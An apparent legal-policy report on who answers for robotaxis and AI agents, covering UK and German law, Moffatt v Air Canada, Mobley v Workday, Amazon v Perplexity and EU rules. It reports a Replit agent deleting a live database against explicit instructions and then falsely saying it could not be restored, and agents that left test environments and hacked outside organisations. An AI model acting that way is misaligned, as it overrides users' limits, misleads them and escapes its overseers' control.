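| Maker only | Fix the software | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Operator only | Change the routes | $50,000 | $600,000 | $650,000 |
| Each for the harm it could avert | Both | $450,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 |

If the law could hold only one company liable and the companies could not bargain, it should choose the operator here, because the operator's measure, better routing, saves $250,000 after its cost, while the maker's saves $100,000. But if better routing cost $270,000, it would save only $30,000, and holding the maker liable would be better.

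A negligence rule could also get both companies to act. American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Both measures pass that test, so each company would have to act or pay for the crashes it should have prevented. But a jury would have to know that the software fix was possible, what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Strict liability requires less of the court because the company makes those calculations itself.

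### When an indemnity contract reaches the lowest cost

The companies can also bring their combined cost to $550,000 by contract, even if the law makes only one of them liable. If injured people could claim only from the operator, the operator could pay the maker $450,000 to fix the software. The maker would make a $50,000 profit, and the operator would avoid $500,000 of harm. The operator's total cost, including $50,000 for routing, would be $600,000, compared with $650,000 without the deal. Subtracting the maker's profit gives a combined cost of $550,000.

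An indemnity can have the same effect. The maker would promise to reimburse the operator for crashes that the software fix would have prevented, in return for a higher licence fee. The maker would then spend $400,000 on the fix to avoid paying $500,000 in reimbursements. The operator would still bear the cost of crashes that better routing could prevent, so it would pay for better routing too.

The indemnity has to depend on what caused the crash. If the maker agreed to cover every crash, the operator would have no financial reason to change its routes, and the total would return to $800,000. Under an equal split, the maker would bear only $250,000 of the $500,000 that its fix could avert, so it would not spend $400,000 on the fix. The operator would bear $150,000 of the $300,000 that changing routes could avert, so it would spend the $50,000, and the total would be $650,000. In this example,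 a fixed split works only if the maker bears between 80% and about 83% of all losses, a range that a contract is unlikely to hit by chance.

### When the contract fails

**Hidden conduct.** The operator can't easily tell whether the maker has fixed the software, and the maker may not see how the operator chooses its routes. An indemnity based on crashes partly solves this, because the maker pays if its fix doesn't work. But the operator still has to prove what caused each crash. If it could prove only 70% of the losses that the software caused, the maker would expect to pay $350,000 and would save money by skipping the $400,000 fix. The operator therefore needs a right to the driving logs, and the maker needs the dispatch records.

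**Insolvency.** If the $500,000 of expected harm is a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million crash, a maker with only $3 million and no insurance can lose at most $3 million. Its expected loss is then $300,000, so it would again skip the fix. The operator would have to pay the victim and could recover only part of the money from the maker. If the law had made the maker alone liable, the victim would bear that shortfall instead. Insurance can prevent this if it covers the whole loss and the insurer charges more to a maker with worse software. Lucid's filing shows that Nuro must carry insurance but redacts the amount.

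A supplier with more bargaining power than the operator might charge $499,000 for the fix and keep nearly all the benefit. That may be unfair, but the fix would still happen. The greater danger is a supplier that offers every customer the same terms, with no indemnity and no access to logs, because it does not want to negotiate individually or reveal its software's faults. A small operator with no other supplier would have to accept those terms, and the fix might never happen.

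Uber has bargaining power over Nuro and Lucid because it is the Lucid service's only ride-hailing platform, has committed to buy thousands of cars, and planned in 2025 to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in both companies. But that power may shrink as the fleet grows. Lucid builds the cars to specifications for Nuro's system, so replacing Nuro after buying 10,000 of them could mean changing their sensors and computers, validating a new automated driving system and applying for new permits. Uber should therefore secure its rights to logs, repairs and compensation before it buys most of the cars.

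## Britain and Germany: laws that name an operator

California puts nearly all of its legal duties on the company that makes the driving software, which leaves Uber and Nuro to divide the work of running a fleet by contract. Britain and Germany have each passed a law that gives the company running the cars legal duties of its own. Germany's law has applied since July 2021, and most of Britain's is due to take effect in late 2027.

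### The two companies in the British Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets the Secretary of State authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally" in the places and conditions that the authorisation lists. The minister must judge safety by published principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". A car counts as driving "legally" if the risk of it breaking a traffic rule is acceptably low.

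Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for making sure the car keeps meeting this test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and a public register will show the company responsible for each car. The law firm CMS expects it to be the manufacturer or developer in most cases (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*), but it could also be a partnership between the two (Slaughter and May, *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*).

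If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, the trip also needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator. This company is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. Ministers have yet to make the regulations that will set its detailed duties, such as maintenance and staffing. In a service like Uber's in the Bay Area, Nuro would probably be the self-driving entity and Uber the operator. A company like Waymo could be both.

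The Act allows but does not require ministers to set up operator licensing. They have little choice in practice, because once the Act is fully in force, it will be a crime to run a driverless car without a licensed operator overseeing the trip. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

### The user-in-charge

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a trip, with a person in the driver's seat who can take over. While the self-driving feature is on, this person is called the user-in-charge and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They are still the driver for other purposes, so they could be convicted of being drunk at the wheel.

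The immunity ends if the car prompts the person to take over and they do not do so within a set period. Even then, the car must deal safely with their failure to respond. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car parked illegally, or tampering with the system to make it drive somewhere it is not authorised to.

A safety driver gets none of this protection, because under the Act a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is watching the road in order to step in immediately. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, would therefore have been an ordinary driver under British law.

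German law is less lenient toward the person in the driver's seat. Under the Road Traffic Act, as published by Haufe, anyone who switches on a highly or fully automated driving function still counts as the driver, even while the car steers itself.

### Fines, suspension and prison

Regulators elsewhere have struggled because software cannot commit an offence. The UK Parliament addressed this by defining a "traffic infraction" as anything the car does that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Officials do not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

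| | Self-driving entity | Licensed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | How the car drives | Detecting and handling problems during the trip |
| When the car commits a traffic infraction | Can be penalised, unless the operator's breach of a licensing rule "wholly caused" it | Can be penalised only if it broke a licensing rule |
| When the company breaks its own rules | Can be penalised | Can be penalised |
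| How it can lose permission | The minister can change, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation | Suspension or withdrawal of its licence, under rules still to be made |

The minister can order either company to fix a problem, make amends to road users or pay a fine. Regulations will set the maximum fine and can tie it to the company's turnover. A fine based on turnover would matter far more to a subsidiary of Alphabet than a fixed sum. The minister can order amends for "inconvenience or annoyance" as well as injury and damage. If a fleet blocked a city's junctions because its operator had broken a staffing rule, the minister could make the operator compensate the people who were delayed.

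In Britain, the minister can suspend a car's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, or on suspicion while officials investigate. That threshold is far lower than the one in Texas. Every large fleet will commit some infractions, so the minister could use this power unreasonably, though companies can appeal.

The most severe penalties apply when a company gives the minister false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety information it is required to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. These offences cover conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash reports. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

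Companies cannot go to prison, so the UK Parliament extended these offences to two groups of people. Regulations can require a company to nominate someone responsible for its safety information. If the company commits an offence, that person does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers also commit the offence if they consent to it or connive in it. If this law had applied to Cruise, the paralegal who drafted the report without knowing about the dragging would have been at less risk than a manager who knew and let it be sent.

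A company might nominate a junior employee to take the blame. The Act requires the nominee's consent but not seniority, so the regulations should require the nominee to have enough authority to see the logs and stop a misleading report.

Officials can also demand documents and require a company to do what it reasonably can to produce a witness. The witness must have done paid work for the company but needs no other connection to Britain. This would cover a remote assistant the company employed in Manila, and officials could question the assistant by video. If a vendor employed the assistant, the company might argue that the assistant worked only for the vendor.

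### Inspectors who do not assign blame

Separate inspectors will investigate crashes and near misses to find their causes, much as the NTSB does in the United States. They will be civil servants with the power to demand evidence, search premises, and require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one suspected of an offence. Their reports may include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an opinion about who is to blame.

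This division should make engineers more willing to explain a design mistake, but only if they trust that the explanation won't be used to prosecute them. The Act leaves it to regulations whether inspectors can pass on what they learn and whether courts can use their reports.

### The insurer pays first

Compensation for people injured by a robotaxi comes from an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, not from these penalties. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly at fault.

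The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the injured person. For example, if a software update had stopped the car from recognising cyclists, the insurer could pay an injured cyclist within months and spend the next few years suing the software maker. The cyclist would not have to wait for experts to resolve a dispute about the code.

The rule applies only when the car is driving itself. It still applies when a remote assistant gives advice, because the software still controls the car. If a remote driver was steering, the injured person would have to use ordinary negligence law and show that the driver was careless.

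### Permits and pilots in 2026

Britain has brought one part of the 2024 Act into force early. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers in self-driving cars, with or without a safety driver. The permit exempts the service from taxi and bus licensing law.

According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), permits can last up to five years, but the first will last about 12 to 18 months. The department expects the whole Act to apply in the second half of 2027. It has also called for evidence on the rest of the framework, including operator licensing.

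Until the full Act applies, a company that wants to run without a safety driver has to join a pilot scheme. A passenger service needs an order exempting its cars from certain vehicle rules, such as the ban on leaving a car unattended. It also needs the government to list the cars as capable of driving themselves, and it needs the passenger permit. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out what the operator must show:

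- It can detect and handle problems with the car, its passengers and its load.
- It maintains the cars and checks them before they go out.
- It limits remote assistance to "advice only" and has tested what happens when the connection fails.
- Its insurance covers the compensation that the 2018 Act requires.

These requirements also apply to any contractor that does part of the operator's job. The advice-only rule would exclude the remote driving that Tesla uses to free stuck cars.

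Companies in the pilot must report certain incidents within 24 hours of learning of them and others within 30 days. Reportable incidents will include traffic infractions as well as collisions, so a company would probably have to report a car that drove into a closed lane and hit nothing. This is an improvement on the American rules, which did not cover Waymo's incursions.

The pilot has weaker penalties than the full Act. As of June 2026, the power to fine a company for breaking its permit conditions was not yet in force, so the main penalty a company faced was losing its permit.

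A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). If the authority does not reply to the government's request within six weeks, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but given no date. The committee wants the power to grant permits transferred to TfL. It also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's more complicated streets.

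Uber and the British software developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in London on September 3, 2026, with a driver in every car. According to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026), Transport for London had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so the person in the driver's seat is legally responsible throughout the trip.

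Popa reported that no company in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process by then. A week later, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributed the delay partly to technical problems and infighting at TfL. No driverless taxi has yet operated under Britain's two-company system.

### Germany's keeper, maker and technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law allows cars to run without a driver in approved operating areas. It divides duties among the car's keeper, its maker and a technical supervisor. A federal regulation, reproduced on the legal reference site Verkehrslexikon, sets out the detailed requirements for each.

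The **keeper** is the person or company that runs a car at its own expense and decides how to use it, whether or not it is the legal owner. For a robotaxi, the keeper would normally be the fleet operator. The government's bill, published by the German parliament (the Bundestag), assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of driverless cars in the foreseeable future.

German keepers have long had to pay for injuries their cars cause, even if nobody was careless, with a narrow exception for events such as natural disasters. The limit on this liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million for a self-driving car, twice the usual amount. The keeper of a driverless car must also maintain its self-driving equipment, make sure someone does the technical supervisor's job, and store data about accidents and the supervisor's interventions.

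A fleet operator could not do the last of these if the software maker kept the data to itself. A Bundestag committee therefore amended the bill to require makers to equip each car so that its keeper can store the required data. Uber would have to negotiate for much of this in its contract with Nuro.

The German industry association Bitkom objects to some of the keeper's duties. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate and argues that compulsory test drives are not always necessary, because the cars constantly check themselves. A fixed interval is crude, since a car that runs all day wears out faster than one that runs only on weekends. But self-checks can fail, as one did in Pony.ai's 2021 crash.

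The maker must assess the car's risks, protect it against hacking and show that its radio link is secure enough. It must also declare that the car meets the legal requirements, supply an operating manual and offer training to the people who will run it.

The **technical supervisor** must be a natural person, not a company. The supervisor can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres, but does not drive the car or have to watch it continuously. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger anyone. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not perform it and must stay in a minimal risk condition.

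A 2026 Bundestag research paper lists the technical supervisor as a new party that can be liable after an accident. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, so a mistake should not normally bankrupt them.

### One wrong answer under both laws

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a street that a road crew has closed for resurfacing. It stops and sends a remote assistant a request to continue. She misreads the picture and approves the request. The car drives between the barriers and breaks a worker's leg. One company wrote the software, while another runs the fleet and employs the assistant.

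| | Britain, with the full Act in force | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the worker first | The car's insurer | The keeper, through its insurer |
| Who answers for entering the closed street | Usually the self-driving entity | The supervisor who approved it, and the keeper if it organised the supervision badly |
| What the software maker answers for | The infraction, if it is the self-driving entity, and any defect | A defect, such as failing to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre |
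| The assistant's own legal position | No special role under the Act, but liable for her own negligence | A technical supervisor with legal duties of her own |

In Britain, the self-driving entity would probably fail to show that the operator "wholly caused" the infraction. It would have to show that the operator broke a licensing rule, and a trained, rested assistant who makes an honest mistake may not have broken any. If the operator had skipped her training, the self-driving entity could still be fined, because its software was designed to continue past the barriers after a single answer from her, and that design is part of the cause. The operator could be fined separately for the missing training.

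In Germany, the assistant would have to be a technical supervisor, because she approves manoeuvres. If the data clearly showed the barriers, she would have breached her duty by approving the route. The maker would also face liability if the car's sensors could detect the worker, because the car should not have carried out the manoeuvre. The keeper pays the worker in either case and can try to recover the money from the maker.

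German prosecutors could charge the supervisor with negligently causing injury. They could not charge her employer, because German criminal law applies only to people, although authorities can impose regulatory fines on companies. The supervisor is a stronger candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone than the remote assistant in Britain because she has a personal legal duty to get the answer right. Prosecutors could also charge a manager who gave her too many cars to handle, but that case would be harder to prove, as the case against Uber was after Tempe.

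### Clear roles and shared causes

Both laws let an injured worker get compensation without first working out which company was at fault. They also let regulators act against the company that runs the fleet. If a British operator had too few staff to respond to queries from its cars, the minister could penalise it without treating it as the maker of the software.

Under the British Act, the self-driving entity can be penalised for an infraction unless the operator wholly caused it. If investigators attributed 90% of an infraction to the operator's poor training and 10% to the software's design, the self-driving entity could still be penalised for the whole infraction. The minister could choose a small fine, but the Act has no formula for dividing a fine between the two companies.

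A good argument for this rule is that the self-driving entity decides what questions the car sends and how it uses the answers, so the entity can protect against a careless assistant by requiring a second opinion. If a small error by the operator were enough to excuse the self-driving entity, each company would blame the other and the infraction might go unpunished. However, an operator whose staff keep making honest mistakes may face no penalty, even though it could have them work more slowly or hire more of them. Ministers could fix this by making the operator's licence depend partly on how often its assistants are right.

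Germany has the opposite problem, because the keeper pays first even when the software was entirely to blame, and has to prove a defect to get its money back. New European Union rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, should help because they treat software as a product and make some defects easier to prove. The keeper's stored data should also help it prove a defect.

Two companies can also each give investigators an honest but incomplete account. After the resurfacing accident, the software maker might report that its car had received permission to proceed, while the operator reported that its assistant had answered a routine question. Both statements could be true without explaining why the car drove past a barrier. The British Act lets ministers require companies to share information with each other and with insurers. If the regulations made operators send the self-driving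 entity every safety-related answer, along with the picture the assistant saw, the maker could not plausibly claim to know only part of what happened.

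## Companies held to answer for AI agents they run

The law on AI agents is less settled than Britain's and Germany's laws on driverless cars. When an agent deletes a customer's records or gives a buyer false information, courts mostly apply older rules on negligence, discrimination and computer crime, and few cases have reached a final judgment.

### Who controls an agent

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI agent to handle booking changes. A model provider built the AI model. An agent platform connected the model to tools for reading emails and issuing refunds, and sells the agent to the hotel chain, its business customer. The guest who writes to the agent is the end user. If the agent cancels a wedding party's rooms by mistake, a florist who loses the wedding order is an affected outsider, who never agreed to anyone's terms.

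| Party | Change the model | Set permissions | See logs | Stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes | Can refuse certain kinds of request | Requests that pass through its servers, for as long as it keeps them | Can cut off an account, but seldom knows what a run is for |
| Agent platform | No, but it chooses the model and writes its instructions | Yes, by deciding which tools the agent has | Usually every step the agent took | Yes |
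| Business customer | No | Yes, within the platform's options | What the platform shows, plus its own systems' records | Usually, if someone is watching |
| End user | No | Sometimes approves a step | Their own conversation | Sometimes |
| Affected outsider | No | No | No | Only by blocking the agent from their own systems |

An agent platform is in much the same position as Uber when it uses Nuro's software. But a hotel that uses the platform's agent has more control than a robotaxi passenger, because the hotel decides whether the agent can issue refunds or only suggest them.

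The table changes if the platform uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The platform can then retrain the model, and the provider may have no information about how customers use it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a company and its chatbot

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the discount on November 17. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

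In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

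The tribunal therefore found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It reasoned that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

This small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It did not explain why it should not be liable, and it relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal. A company with clear terms and a stronger argument might do better. Air Canada also gave no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a supplier should share the cost.

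The Civil Resolution Tribunal's treatment of missing evidence may prove as useful as its view of chatbots. Moffatt's only evidence that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way was a remembered phone call. Air Canada could easily have proved the real fare but did not, so the tribunal assumed that the airline's records would not have helped its case. People harmed by an AI agent will often be in Moffatt's position, because the company holds the logs.

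### Mobley v. Workday: a supplier treated as its customers' agent

Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it, claiming that its recommendations disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. He claimed that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a party that acts on another's behalf. He did not claim that it was his actual or prospective employer.

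Federal discrimination laws define an "employer" to include an employer's agents, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. In July 2024, the federal court in Northern California let the case against Workday proceed on that basis, finding it plausible that employers had delegated to the company their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, that finding depended heavily on how much of the decision the software made.

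In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group that may include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday then argued, as HR Dive reported, that federal age law does not let applicants sue over disparate impact, which is when a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way in other cases. The judge in Mobley's case disagreed, and she has refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (July 2026).

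In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state, because Workday designs and runs its screening tools from there.

These rulings assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated. Bussing sums up the widely reported March 2026 order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

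Still, letting applicants sue Workday makes sense because it can check whether the same bias appears at hundreds of employers, much as a fleet operator can compare its cars, while each employer sees only its own applicants. Employers keep their own duty to avoid discrimination even when Workday is treated as their agent.

Mobley's argument depends on how discrimination laws define an employer, so it would not help the florist in the hotel example. She would have to show that the hotel or its supplier owed her a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to award damages to a stranger who has lost only money.

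### Replit's deleted database

The best-known failure of an agent platform, which never reached court, happened on Replit in July 2025. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent, which at the time ran on models from other companies, including Anthropic. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was publishing a daily account of building an application with it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

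Lemkin then received messages from the agent saying that he could not restore the data. This was false, and he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. The company began automatically separating the development database from the live one. It also worked on a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without letting it alter anything.

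Replit could make these changes quickly and without modifying the model. Lemkin had only told the agent not to change the data, while the platform could prevent it from doing so. The difference is like that between telling a robotaxi's software to avoid a street and putting the street outside its service area.

The model provider may share some of the blame. A model that ignores a plain instruction is arguably defective, and it might ignore instructions on other platforms. But the provider had no way to know which of Replit's databases were live or whether a customer had a backup. Customers could have kept their own backups, and an experienced software company probably should have. Replit, however, sold its service to people with no programming experience, many of whom would not have known that their development and live data were in the same place.

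### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose act is it?

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser contacts Amazon, and according to the court's account, Perplexity's servers never do so directly.

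In October 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them (Amazon, 2025). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

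On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the assistant, "however advanced", a tool, and concluded that the user was accessing Amazon because the user's browser sent the requests. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

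The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges kept the ruling narrow and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." If an agent ran in Perplexity's data centre and contacted Amazon from there, Perplexity might be the one accessing the store. Ropes & Gray therefore advise developers to consider carefully which computer makes the connection. The location of that computer is a strange basis for deciding who should answer for an agent, because users have no more control over an agent on their laptop than over one that runs elsewhere.

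Nobody treats a robotaxi passenger as the driver just because the passenger chose the destination. The court had a reason to treat the shopper differently, since judges read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. It also decided only who "accessed" Amazon, so if the assistant ordered ten televisions when the user had asked for one, a court could still hold Perplexity liable for careless design.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new complaint based on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the statement was about which computers contacted Amazon,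 the accusation could undermine the basis of the ruling.

At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta. People who used Muse on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit had left Amazon free to enforce its terms. But the most obvious party to those terms is the customer, who did not design Muse and cannot make it identify itself. Amazon is sensibly suing Perplexity rather than Perplexity's users, but Amazon's terms would allow it to close a customer's account over an agent's behaviour.

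### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants in cases over harm allegedly caused by an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This would rule out an argument like Air Canada's. The law applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the system, including the model provider, the platform and the business customer.

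The law does not make any of them liable. The injured person must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. A defendant may still argue that it did not cause or could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault.

Under AB 316, if an agent like Replit's deleted a Californian customer's data, the platform could not blame the agent, but it could blame the company that made the model. That company could reply that the platform should never have given the agent access to live data. Unlike Britain's Act, AB 316 sets no default answer, so the court would have to decide between them.

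The foreseeability defence is probably the most useful one left, but it will weaken as failures become public. In early 2025, a platform might have persuaded a jury that it had not expected an agent to delete a live database. After the Replit incident, that claim would be much harder to believe.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for professional purposes. In the hotel example, the company that made the model is the model's provider, the platform that sells the agent under its own brand is the system's provider, and the hotel is a deployer. Because the platform is itself a provider, it is harder for it to pass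 every question to the company that supplies the model.

Most of the heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider.

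A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The hotel would make this last kind of change if it used its booking agent to rank applicants for receptionist jobs. The original provider would then have to cooperate and hand over technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid much of this duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and the hotel would still have to show that a system it did not build meets the rules.

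The Act applies in stages:

| Duties | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those model duties | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027, under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026; originally August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028, under the same amendments; originally August 2, 2027 |

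Many agents fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. An agent that writes code or issues refunds can do expensive damage, but the Act does not classify systems by potential financial loss.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies but does not create a right to damages. Compensation may come from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product, including software that customers use over the internet.

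If a defective component caused the harm, its maker can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. A model inside an agent could well count as a component. The injured person could then claim full compensation from either the platform or the model provider, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other. Neither could use its contract terms to avoid the claim.

The directive also addresses missing logs. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. It can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

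However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss of data not used for work. A family could claim if an agent erased its photographs. The directive would not have covered Lemkin's business database, Moffatt's overpriced ticket, or Mobley's lost job opportunity. Claims for the most common losses from office agents will therefore still depend on national law and contracts.

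### Who pays under the contracts

Model providers' standard terms for businesses leave most of the risk with their customers. Under their terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed a copyright or other intellectual property. Neither made a similar promise about an agent that deleted files or sent money to the wrong person. Both companies' terms did not guarantee that the model's output would be accurate and, with some exceptions, capped liability at about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

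OpenAI's terms also required its business customers to cover it for outside claims that arose from the applications they built, even though only OpenAI could change the model. Lucid's contract with Uber, by contrast, calls for Nuro to cover claims about the software that Nuro controls.

A liability cap can leave the customer bearing most of a loss. In a hypothetical case, a dental practice pays a platform $1,200 a year for an agent that manages appointments. The agent wipes the calendar, and the practice loses $40,000. If the platform has capped its liability at a year's fees, it owes at most $1,200, and the practice bears at least $38,800.

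Now suppose a change to the model causes the same failure at 5,000 practices on one morning, and they lose $200 million in total. The platform owes them at most $6 million. If the platform paid the model provider $2 million over the past year, it can recover at most that amount from the provider, even if the provider's change caused the entire loss. The practices bear at least $194 million in losses from a change they did not choose and probably did not know about.

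A fair argument for caps is that a company charging $100 a month cannot promise to cover every loss its customers might suffer, and does not know which of them keep irreplaceable records. The practice knows what its calendar is worth and could keep a copy for a few dollars. If the platform had to cover everything, it would raise prices for careful and careless customers alike.

That argument works best for losses the customer can easily prevent. It is much weaker for a payment the agent cannot reverse or a permission the customer could not turn off. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap, as Uber can with Nuro, but a dental practice has to accept the standard terms or go without the agent.

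Caps also bind only the companies that agreed to them. A patient who missed urgent treatment because of the wiped calendar could sue the practice, the platform or the provider, and the cap would not reduce the claim. The practice might well be the easiest to sue, since it owed the patient a clear duty of care, but it could then pass on only $1,200 of what it had to pay.

### When the model provider runs the agents

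In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had left a test environment and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. The companies had built the models and were running the tests themselves, so neither could blame a platform or a customer.

In October the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. A second round of questions covered how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026)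 reports that both had replied by November 24. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the replies but would not give the number of incidents.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has not found that either company broke the law. If it did, it could fine that company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

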